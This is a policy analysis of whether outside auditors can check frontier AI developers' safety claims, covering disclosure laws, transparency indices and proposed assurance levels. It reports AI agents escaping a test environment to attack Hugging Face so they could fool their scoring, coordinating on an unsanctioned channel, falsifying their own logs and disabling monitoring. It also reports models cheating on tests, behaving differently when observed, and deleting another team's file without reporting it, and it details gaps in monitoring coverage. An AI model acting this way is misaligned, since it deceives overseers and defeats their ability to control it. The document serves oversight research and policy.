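A compulsory hold before release would matter more. If a government held each model for 30 days, a company with a three-month lead over a foreign rival would lose a third of its lead in the market. Its researchers could keep working during the hold, though, so it would not necessarily lose any of its technical lead.

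Recent events support another fear, that officials will misuse the power to stop a model. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), Londoño criticises the June export-control order on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The order covered foreign nationals even inside the United States, and Anthropic found it so hard to apply that it shut the models off for everyone. The company said it had previously tested the models with officials and received assurances that they were safe. The government published no expert evaluation to justify the order, and Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get the controls lifted.

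Londoño concludes that the voluntary system had become "a licensing system in disguise". He thinks a formal regulator like the Food and Drug Administration would be a mistake for AI, though it would at least have to give reasons and allow appeals. He wants Congress to set clear criteria limited to significant risks. This is a strong argument against letting officials decide without published rules, but it doesn't count against independent checks. Cato preferred the June draft's private verifiers to government vetting, because the verifiers might expose officials who "cry wolf" to block a company they disliked.

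AEI's Bronwyn Howell would shift some attention from developers to the industries that use AI. *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (2026) argues that managing risks in those industries matters as much as managing those of frontier models, and that developers can't do it alone. Bank and hospital regulators do know more about how AI could fail in their sectors. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing, before any customer's regulator could have been involved.

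### Disclosure as a way to gather evidence

A more moderate position is that governments should require disclosure now and use what they learn to decide on later rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) helped shape this approach. It offered legislators principles based on the available research, without supporting or opposing particular bills.

The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, by Ziosi and others, describes an "evidence dilemma": governments that act too early may entrench policies that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report presents California's SB 53 as a way out because the law generates evidence for later policy. But it calls the law a critical first step that should not be the final chapter. It therefore supports starting with disclosure but not stopping there.

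The problem with this plan is that a state can collect summaries for years without learning whether they are accurate, because an honest summary and a misleading one can look the same. To find out, somebody has to compare some of the summaries with the underlying records.

That wouldn't require a full audit regime. Suppose one in five safety summaries leaves out an important bad result. If outsiders checked ten summaries at random and always spotted such omissions, they would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.8^10). A small programme like this would answer the trade groups' question about whether audits work, and it would need far fewer auditors than a full regime. CCIA's proposed study of whether auditors and standards exist would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether any developer's claims are true.

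### Too much comfort from a clean audit

Some people who want stricter rules also distrust compliance audits. The Midas Project, which tracks changes to and violations of AI companies' safety policies, complains that companies write their own safety standards and grade themselves against them. Its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* calls those standards largely inadequate. If an outside auditor did the grading, companies would still write the standards.

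One concern is that people will read too much into a clean audit. Suppose one developer in five has inadequate safeguards, and the auditor checks only whether each company follows its own framework. Inadequate developers might then pass almost as often as adequate ones, say 90% of the time compared with 95%. About 19% of the developers that pass would still have inadequate safeguards (0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.76)), so a clean audit should barely change anyone's mind about whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. If a hospital choosing a model or a legislator considering a tougher law takes it to mean that the chance of inadequate safeguards has fallen to 5%, the audit has made their decision worse.

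ARI has a related worry about private verifiers and argues that no arrangement of private firms can replace the government's authority to act when those firms fail.

The risk that a compliance audit will reassure people too much is a good reason not to call it proof of safety. It is a weaker reason to prefer disclosure alone, since a polished safety framework that nobody has checked can have the same effect. The auditor would at least catch a company that skipped its promised tests. To reduce the risk, legislators could easily require each audit report to state plainly at the top that the auditor did not judge the safeguards.

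### Substitutes for a mandate

Even without a mandate, insurers, customers and investors might insist on outside checks because they have money at stake, and courts could also put pressure on developers.

**Liability.** If a developer had to pay for the harm its models caused, it might hire outsiders to find problems early and to show a court that it had been careful. This incentive is weaker for the largest disasters. A company worth $50 billion that causes $500 billion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it, so it has too little reason to prevent the rest.

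The new state laws add little here. Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts, so victims must rely on ordinary negligence and similar claims. Some opponents of audits also resist liability. The White House's March framework, as the Taxpayers Protection Alliance quotes it, disapproves of penalising developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models. OpenAI backed a liability shield in Illinois in the spring, before it endorsed the audit law. Anyone who rejects both audits and liability has to explain what else would make a careless developer change.

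Insurers that have to pay for accidents want to know how likely they are, and this has led to outside testing before. Malackowski and Malackowski write that an insurance investigator opened the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories in Chicago in 1894, when electrical fires were burning down buildings and manufacturers insisted that their products were safe. But AI catastrophes are too rare to count the way insurers could count fires. An insurer also cares only about losses up to its policy limit. If it covers $500 million, it pays the same for a $1 billion disaster as for a $100 billion one.

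**Customers and government purchasing.** A bank or a defence ministry could refuse to buy a model until an outsider had checked it. OpenAI's June framework would use government purchasing this way, but Khan points out that it relies on assessors who would have to build their industry almost from scratch. The trade groups' complaint about missing auditors therefore applies to this substitute too. Buyers also care most about dangers to themselves. A hospital, for example, will ask whether a model leaks patient records before asking whether it helps someone else make a weapon.

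**Securities law.** Public companies may not mislead investors about anything important to the value of their shares. This applies to Anthropic, which went public in November 2026. If it made a false safety claim and its shares fell when the truth came out, investors could sue. The sums could be far larger than the state penalties. A 5% fall in the shares of a company worth $1 trillion erases $50 billion in value, while the maximum penalty for a first violation in Illinois is $1 million. But in a typical fraud suit, investors must show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about it. Vague promises to take safety seriously are rarely enough to support a suit. The company's financial auditor checks its accounts but has no general duty to check its safety tests.

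There is little public evidence that any of these pressures has led to a thorough outside check of a frontier developer's safety claims. Developers do invite private evaluators and government testers in, but voluntarily and on terms they negotiate. The closest the market has come to providing a check may be the Fable affair, in which, Londoño reports, another private company warned of a way around the model's safeguards. The public learned of the affair from the press and got no independent account of whether the warning was justified.

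## How reliable developers' own reports have been

Disclosure is enough only if developers' reports are mostly accurate and complete, and people who have looked at the record disagree about whether they are. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI deceived the public about the safety of its testing. OpenAI answers that it has published detailed accounts of its own failures and let outsiders investigate them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has praised OpenAI's openness. But according to The Decoder, METR also wants every company to log incidents of AI misbehaviour systematically, and independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones or at least review the findings.

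A developer's report can mislead people in several ways. The developer can make a false statement or leave out something important. It can report an accident late, because it chose to wait or because it hadn't noticed. It can also make an honest mistake about what its own models did. An audit would catch some of these failures much more easily than others.

Outsiders have mostly looked inside AI companies by invitation or after an accident, so the cases they found can show that a kind of failure happens, but not how often.

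### Scores for openness

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a Stanford-led study, scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main models. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. According to Stanford HAI, xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their models' risks or how they reduce them. The average is low even without those two companies, at about 45.

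Some of the fall may be because the researchers changed their questions and added companies they hadn't scored before. A score also partly reflects whether the company cooperated. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted their own transparency reports, while the researchers wrote the other six, including Anthropic's.

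The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, ranked in the middle. The researchers suspect that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. A low score is good evidence of omissions, but companies earn points for disclosing a result whether or not it is right, so a high score is poor evidence of accuracy.

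Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety more directly. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that companies could fill in. These are the overall grades from July 2026, with three of the six subject grades:

| Company | Overall (score) | Information sharing | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B+ | C+ | B- |
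| OpenAI | C (2.28) | B- | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | B- | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D | F | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | D- | F | F |

The top three companies all did better on sharing information than on assessing risk, so a company can be fairly open about mediocre testing. OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai had slipped since the previous edition in December 2025, while Meta had improved.

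These grades are opinions, and the panel isn't neutral about regulation. One member, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI rules. The panel also had no right to see internal records. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its work with outside testers, based on evidence gathered up to 3 June. Five weeks later, OpenAI's agents began the activity that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. The panel gave OpenAI only a C+, but nobody reading public documents in June could have known how poorly the company was watching its own tests.

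The panel did compare some promises with later conduct, and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it. An auditor would find nothing false in the reporting of a company that openly drops a pledge, but anyone who relied on that pledge now has less protection than they expected.

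### California's first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. As American and European deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute. Its reviewers complained that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. The law probably helped to produce these fuller frameworks, but it still allowed companies to be vague.

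The public can't yet judge the incident reports, because California's first summary isn't due until January 2027. A year after the law passed, the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues still left open how much detail frameworks need and how officials should sort the incident information they receive. They also thought California would have to ensure that developers gave it enough information about serious incidents.

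One accusation of a breach shows how hard the law is for outsiders to apply. In early February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and said it was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk level in the company's framework. The Midas Project said that at that level the framework required safeguards against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI seemed to have released the model without them.

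OpenAI denied breaking California's AI safety law, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work alone for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. It also said that its tests and its internal safety group had found no such autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

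Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, read the same documents and found nothing ambiguous in them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the episode especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company only has to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

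Both sides argued from published text, which can't settle the dispute. An auditor could read what OpenAI's staff wrote before the release. If those records already treated autonomy as a condition, the company probably followed its real policy but worded it badly. If the condition first appeared when the model was nearly ready, OpenAI changed its framework to fit the launch. Even after determining whether OpenAI had complied, the auditor would struggle to judge whether the substitute tests were adequate.

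### The break-in that OpenAI didn't notice

The July 2026 incident is the best-documented test of a developer's account of itself. OpenAI was running its agents through a hacking test, without the safeguards it puts on public models, when they got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives this sequence from OpenAI's report:

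- The main activity began on 8 July, and the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July.
- Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July.
- OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data.
- An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.
- OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI told the public within a day of getting the evidence, so a legal deadline that starts at discovery would not have made it move faster. The delay came in the nine days between the height of the attack and the discovery. OpenAI later conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

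OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate, and both sides published on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) added to the public record that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that people had earlier believed only one or two agents were involved.

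The investigators also corrected early accounts, including Hugging Face's, that the agents wanted the answers to the test. METR found that the agents could already produce answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. Nobody seems to have lied about this. Hugging Face had seen intruders taking test data and made a reasonable guess, which turned out to be wrong when someone read the agents' reasoning.

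METR's investigation provided strong evidence about the agents but much weaker evidence about the company. OpenAI set the investigation's dates and its seven questions, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's internal investigation and the repairs it planned. METR did not see OpenAI's own report, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, before publication and had no mandate to confirm it. That report relied for validation on advisers OpenAI had engaged, including the security firm CrowdStrike. Because the two reports appeared on the same day, a casual reader could easily have thought that METR had checked OpenAI's.

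The investigators also worked under tight constraints. Three of them spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They had planned to spend two, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised problems with the data. They received about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read, so they had to use AI agents for much of the analysis, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a minor part in the incident, did most of that work. They couldn't question the experimental model that had done most of the damage because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

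OpenAI paid METR no fee but gave it roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. METR says OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise.

METR is also unusually frank in saying that it depends on good relations with developers and worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting anyone in next time. It says this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but it stands by its substantive findings. This is a good reason to believe the criticisms METR did publish, since it had an incentive to leave them out, and to be more careful about treating a lack of criticism as a sign that nothing was wrong.

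Forlini also noticed that OpenAI didn't publish the instructions it had given the agents, so outsiders can't tell whether different wording might have made the attack less likely. OpenAI's report didn't include any code either, although Hugging Face had included some in its own account a month before.

### Two reviews of internal monitoring

METR has also checked how well developers monitor the agents they use in-house, and one of these reviews mostly supported the developer. In March, METR (2026) reported that its researcher David Rein had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. Anthropic had described many of those systems in a published report on the risk that its Opus 4.6 model would commit sabotage. Rein found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic then fixed, but none severely undermined the report's major claims.

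Disclosure looks better in this case than in the others. Anthropic published specific claims and gave Rein, an outsider, substantial access, and the findings were reasonably favorable. But Rein examined only a subset of the systems, and Anthropic had agreed to the exercise. Even if one in three such reports were seriously misleading, a check of a single report would still have a two-in-three chance of a favorable result.

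The second review, at OpenAI, was less favourable. Rein and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research worked there from 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed the break-in, until 11 August. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), they say they could see the company's code, internal documents and monitoring settings, and interviewed about a dozen staff. They mainly wanted to know what share of the agents' work OpenAI monitored and whether an agent could, in principle, defeat the monitoring. They found several new vulnerabilities. METR put the monitored share of internal agent traffic at roughly 75% to 94%, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026).

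Those figures describe the system as it was on and before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. They show that an agent could have escaped notice, but not that any did. OpenAI says it has since repaired every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that METR hasn't evaluated that claim.

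Two people found these problems in three weeks. If OpenAI had arranged the same exercise in the spring, it might have learned of some of the gaps before July. But people outside the company would have learned little unless OpenAI chose to tell them. The full 61-page findings went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff, and the public got a shorter post.

### What California alleges

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, and his claims have not yet gone to trial. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI in fact broke its own internal policies and, weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped from the test environment.

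If the assurances were as he describes and OpenAI knew its oversight didn't work, they would be false statements. If it believed the oversight worked, they would be closer to a careless but honest error. METR's investigation didn't cover who knew what in June, so it doesn't settle which is true.

OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he says the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Anyone relying on the public disclosures would have greatly underestimated how often this happened. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI hid serious accidents, because some of the incidents may have been trivial or still under investigation. SB 53 requires a report on a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so the law may not have covered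 most of them.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. If that's right, OpenAI showed far more to three researchers it had invited than to a state with legal powers. The researchers received over a thousand unredacted transcripts on condition that OpenAI set the questions, whereas the state could choose its own.

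OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He has some support from The Decoder, which reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic had disclosed similar ones. His complaint is fair, but it doesn't address the charge of deception.

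Boone also notes that Bonta's lawsuit used OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including its October admission that agents inside the company could disable monitoring. Self-reporting worked in that case because OpenAI revealed something damaging that outsiders might not have found. The lawsuit could discourage similar admissions. A legal duty to disclose reduces that problem, but only for the facts it covers.

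The caption of the complaint cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53, the state's new safety law. Bonta wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, he is also seeking a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, which could be worth much more. SB 53 was therefore not the obvious choice for addressing the most serious known incident since it took effect.

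### What an audit would have caught

An annual compliance audit like the Illinois one would have helped with some of these failures. The table assumes a competent auditor with access to the relevant records.

| Failure | Example | Would a compliance audit catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The alleged assurance of constant oversight | Probably, if it concerned catastrophic risk or the company's framework |
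| Omission | The 50 or so incidents that OpenAI allegedly didn't disclose | Only if the law or the framework required disclosure |
| Late report | The nine days before OpenAI traced the attack to its agents | Not at the time, though an earlier audit might have found weak monitoring |
| Honest error | The mistaken account of the agents' motive | Rarely, because the company's own records may contain the same mistake |

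False statements are the easiest to catch because the auditor can check a definite claim against the records. If a company says it monitors all its agents but its logs cover only four-fifths of them, the statement is wrong. The audit would also discourage such statements, because the people drafting them would know that someone was going to check.

Omissions are harder for audits to address, and they may be the most common failure. Both indices found that developers left a lot undisclosed, and the largest discrepancy Bonta alleges is between what OpenAI knew and what it published. An auditor who discovered 50 undisclosed incidents would have no deviation to report if neither the statute nor the framework required the company to disclose them. A broader definition of a reportable incident, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would help Illinois more on this point than a more thorough auditor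 would.

An auditor who comes once a year can't shorten a nine-day delay, though the continuous assessments in the FRONTIER Act would have a better chance. An annual auditor could more usefully test beforehand whether the company would notice an escaped agent at all. Rein and Kaufman did roughly that, but the Illinois act doesn't clearly entitle an auditor to do it.

Catching honest errors requires redoing the analysis, not just checking that a summary matches a file. METR overturned the accepted explanation of the agents' motive by reading their reasoning, which cost about $400,000 in computing for a single week of activity. But some agents had tampered with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small. An auditor who accepted a developer's logs without checking them would have included those falsehoods in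 the audit.

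## Whether outside auditors can check a frontier developer

Outside auditors can already check whether a frontier developer followed its own procedures, if the developer lets them read its records and question its staff. Neither the auditors nor the developer can yet establish that a model is safe. How much an audit can establish beyond compliance with procedures depends mostly on how long the auditors stay and what they are allowed to examine.

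### How an audit would run

No American developer has yet had a compulsory safety audit, but outsiders have tried most of an audit's steps in voluntary reviews. Brundage and colleagues combine these steps into a process modelled partly on accounting.

The auditor and the developer first agree on which models, risks and parts of the company the audit will cover. A developer has many models, including unreleased ones and versions for particular customers, so an audit can be right about the main chatbot and miss a riskier model that only employees use. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as a whole and be free to widen the scope when they find something.

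The auditor needs access to records, models and people. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily". For example, an auditor might see from a log that a biology test stopped halfway, but may have to ask someone why. It is therefore a weakness that the Illinois act doesn't mention interviews. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against the developer, as financial auditors do.

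An outside auditor can rerun some of the developer's tests and add new ones. It should decide what counts as a pass before seeing any results, and keep its test questions secret so the developer can't train the next model on them.

The developer then sees the draft findings and can correct factual errors, which also gives it a chance to pressure the auditor. One recent review shows how to limit that problem. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the risk from its models automating AI research was low. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. After Anthropic drafted changes, METR updated its review to take them into account. METR published both versions of the review, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see what changed its opinion. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, its evidence included five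 passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

The company's board gets the full report, and the public gets a summary or a redacted copy. Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor attest that any summary the company publishes is fair.

### Four levels of assurance

"The auditor found no problems" means little unless readers know how hard the auditor looked. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

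| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents; a few interviews | There are no glaring problems, if the company's own statements are true |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Several months | Some of the models' internals; samples of test logs; records of computing use and release decisions; interviews across the company | The auditor would notice carelessness or cherry-picked results in the areas it sampled, but might miss deliberate deception |
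| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | The internals of every model; training data; any process or decision; internal messages about safety | The auditor would notice most concealment |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the computing hardware; surprise inspections by several independent teams | The conclusion holds even if a well-funded company is trying to cheat |

By one very rough estimate, an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year.

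In January 2026 they rated the best existing practice AAL-1. They count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to sabotage anything important, among the first examples. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. With enough investment, they thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 possibly during 2027.

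Practice has improved since then, though probably not by a full level. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI in-house. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

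The assessment looked at whole companies, as is typical of AAL-2, but it covered only one month. Any company could also have withdrawn without the public knowing, until it approved the use of its confidential information. A legal duty to be audited would remove that option.

Anthropic has since gone further. In October, it said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. If the team stays for months and can check records for itself, this would be a reasonable example of AAL-2.

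### One claim at four levels

Suppose a developer announces: "We tested this model for biological-weapons risk before release and it stayed below our threshold."

At AAL-1, auditors would read the test report, interview the people who wrote it, and ask the model biology questions of their own with the safety filters off. If the model gave correct instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, that would cast doubt on the claim. If it didn't, the auditors could say that a few weeks of testing had found no evidence against the claim. But they would mostly have to trust the company that it had tested the current version of the model and run all the tests its report describes.

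An AAL-2 auditor would read a sample of the logs, rerun some of the tests, and compare the tested model's statistical "signature" with that of the model the public is using. It would also read the record of the release decision to see whether anyone looked at the test score before approving the launch.

A company's safety claim could still be false if the problem lay outside the sample of tests an auditor reran. Suppose the company ran 40 biology tests and misreported two of them. An auditor who reran 10 at random would have only a 44% chance of picking at least one misreported test, and rerunning 20 would raise that to 76%. The company could also have left a set of tests with worrying results out of the records.

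Fooling the auditor would be much harder at AAL-3. The auditor would be there when the company decided to stop the tests, and could read a message proposing to stop before the score got any worse. It would also track the company's computing power, so a large hidden training run would leave some of that power unaccounted for. To hide something, the company would have to tamper with the monitoring systems or get several people to lie consistently.

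To cheat at AAL-4, the company would also have to get past hardware checks and unannounced inspections. Brundage and colleagues intend this level for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, in which each side assumes that the other will cheat. It would be excessive for checking whether one company ran its biology tests. Even then, someone might cheat in a way that the inspectors had not considered.

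An auditor at any of these levels could confirm every word of the claim even if the model can help someone make a weapon. The company's threshold might be too high, or the testers might have failed to draw out what the model can do. If they tried 300 times without success, the model could still succeed about 1% of the time, because a model with that success rate has about a 5% chance of failing 300 times in a row (0.99^300). That calculation covers only the kinds of attempt the testers thought of, and someone may find a better one soon after release.

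### What auditors can settle now

| Claim | Can an auditor settle it now? |
|---|---|
| We ran the test before release | Yes, from logs, dates and interviews |
| We tested the version we released | Usually, with AAL-2 access |
| The score was below our threshold | Yes, for the tests on record |
| A filter screens questions about pathogens | Yes, that it exists and is switched on |
| The filter stops people who want a weapon | Only for the attacks that testers have tried |
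| We have no riskier model that we haven't mentioned | Not with confidence below AAL-3 |
| The model is safe | No |

Auditors can settle claims about what a company did, but most of the claims they can't settle are about what a model might do. Khan points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even biological and cyber capabilities. An auditor can still give a good expert opinion on whether a model is dangerous, but another competent auditor might disagree.

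Tests also become less useful as models improve. METR's best-known measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to score above 16 hours, where METR's existing tasks no longer give reliable measurements. METR said the tasks could still identify a much more capable model, but not support precise comparisons. If a company set a threshold in that range, both the company and its auditor would have trouble showing whether a model had crossed it.

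### Models that notice the examiner

An AI model may behave differently when it detects a test, a difficulty that auditors of financial accounts don't face. If a model deliberately did badly on a biology test, the company's record of the score would be accurate, but the score would understate the model's ability.

In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who they appeared to be working for. Krywko reports the effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says such statements no longer appear in newer models' reasoning.

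Models also cheat on tests. Britain's AI Security Institute gave five models a set of hacking tests, and all five took shortcuts that the rules banned, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time, so an auditor can't rely on asking them. The institute used another AI model to look for cheating in the records of the test runs, and warns that its figures are lower bounds because that model may have missed some. An auditor has to read these records to tell whether a model got a high score by cheating or a low score by holding back.

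This is not getting easier. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on the institute's own testing, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening.

Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behavior when it has not detected that it is being observed. This is a good way to check whether test results carry over to ordinary use, although Steinhardt objects that it won't reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors would need inside access to do this, because the developer holds the records of ordinary use.

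### What outsiders can test without permission

Some testing needs no inside access. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 17 sets of tests and compares how often 20 models cheat when they work as agents. Each model faced 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan ran every variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating included tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries that the agent should have respected. One agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

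OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 8.0% and 62.8%. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be chance, though a difference between 0.8% and 1.1% might be. Customers choosing an agent can use these results without waiting for an auditor or a law.

Gray Swan can also name and rank companies. METR, which depended on the companies' cooperation for its *Frontier Risk Report*, tried not to invite comparisons between them.

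But outside tests can't replace an audit. Gray Swan tests released models, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face included an unreleased model running without the public safeguards. How often a model cheats in simulated tasks may also poorly predict what it does in real ones. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says METR put little weight on benchmarks of this general kind when it judged whether companies' agents might attempt something harmful.

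The tracker's biology results show the same limit. Single attempts to get past the safeguards against helping with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time with Gemini 4 Neon. These figures would refute a company's claim that its safeguards were unbreakable, but they don't show whether the company tested its model before release, what its threshold was, or whether the answers would have been much use to someone making a weapon.

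### Yearly audits and monthly releases

Gray Swan's tracker lists five models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. Companies also change filters and instructions on existing models without announcing a new model. An audit that covers a calendar year and takes three months to write will appear nearly 15 months after the models released that January, when customers may have stopped using them.

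The delay matters less for a compliance audit than for a judgement about danger. An auditor can check whether the company followed its procedure for every release that year, and will probably catch a company that regularly skips tests. An isolated lapse is easier to miss. If a company releases six major models and skips the biology tests for one, an auditor who examines two at random has a one-in-three chance of picking that model. Checking the dates and test logs for all six takes little work, so auditors should do it for every model and sample only for slower checks.

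Brundage and colleagues would time each check according to what it covers. Auditors would review how the company governs itself once or twice a year, conduct a review after each major release or serious incident, and automatically monitor things that change daily. An auditor's approval would lapse when the company changed the model significantly. METR prefers periodic assessments of the whole company to assessments of one model at its launch, at least for the danger that agents act against their developers' wishes.

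### Who could do the work

Perhaps a dozen private organisations can do part of this work. METR and Redwood Research look for ways that agents could escape control, Apollo Research tests models for deception, SecureBio specialises in biological risks, and Transluce and Gray Swan study how models behave. Large firms such as Accenture and the product-safety company UL Solutions could add staff and experience of formal assessments. Anthropic already uses METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

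Specialist auditors are short of staff. David Rein, a METR researcher, both carried out the review of Anthropic's internal monitoring in the spring and worked on the one at OpenAI in the summer. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. Few organisations could manage that alone, so Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to hire specialists for the parts it can't do.

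The total number of auditors needed isn't huge. If eight companies each needed 12 auditors for six months, the work would occupy 48 people full time for a year. At $600,000 per person a year, that comes to about $29 million, which companies with more than $500 million each in revenue can easily afford. Finding 48 people without a stake in the result is harder, because many experts own shares in the developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but let other team members hold them if they disclose it.

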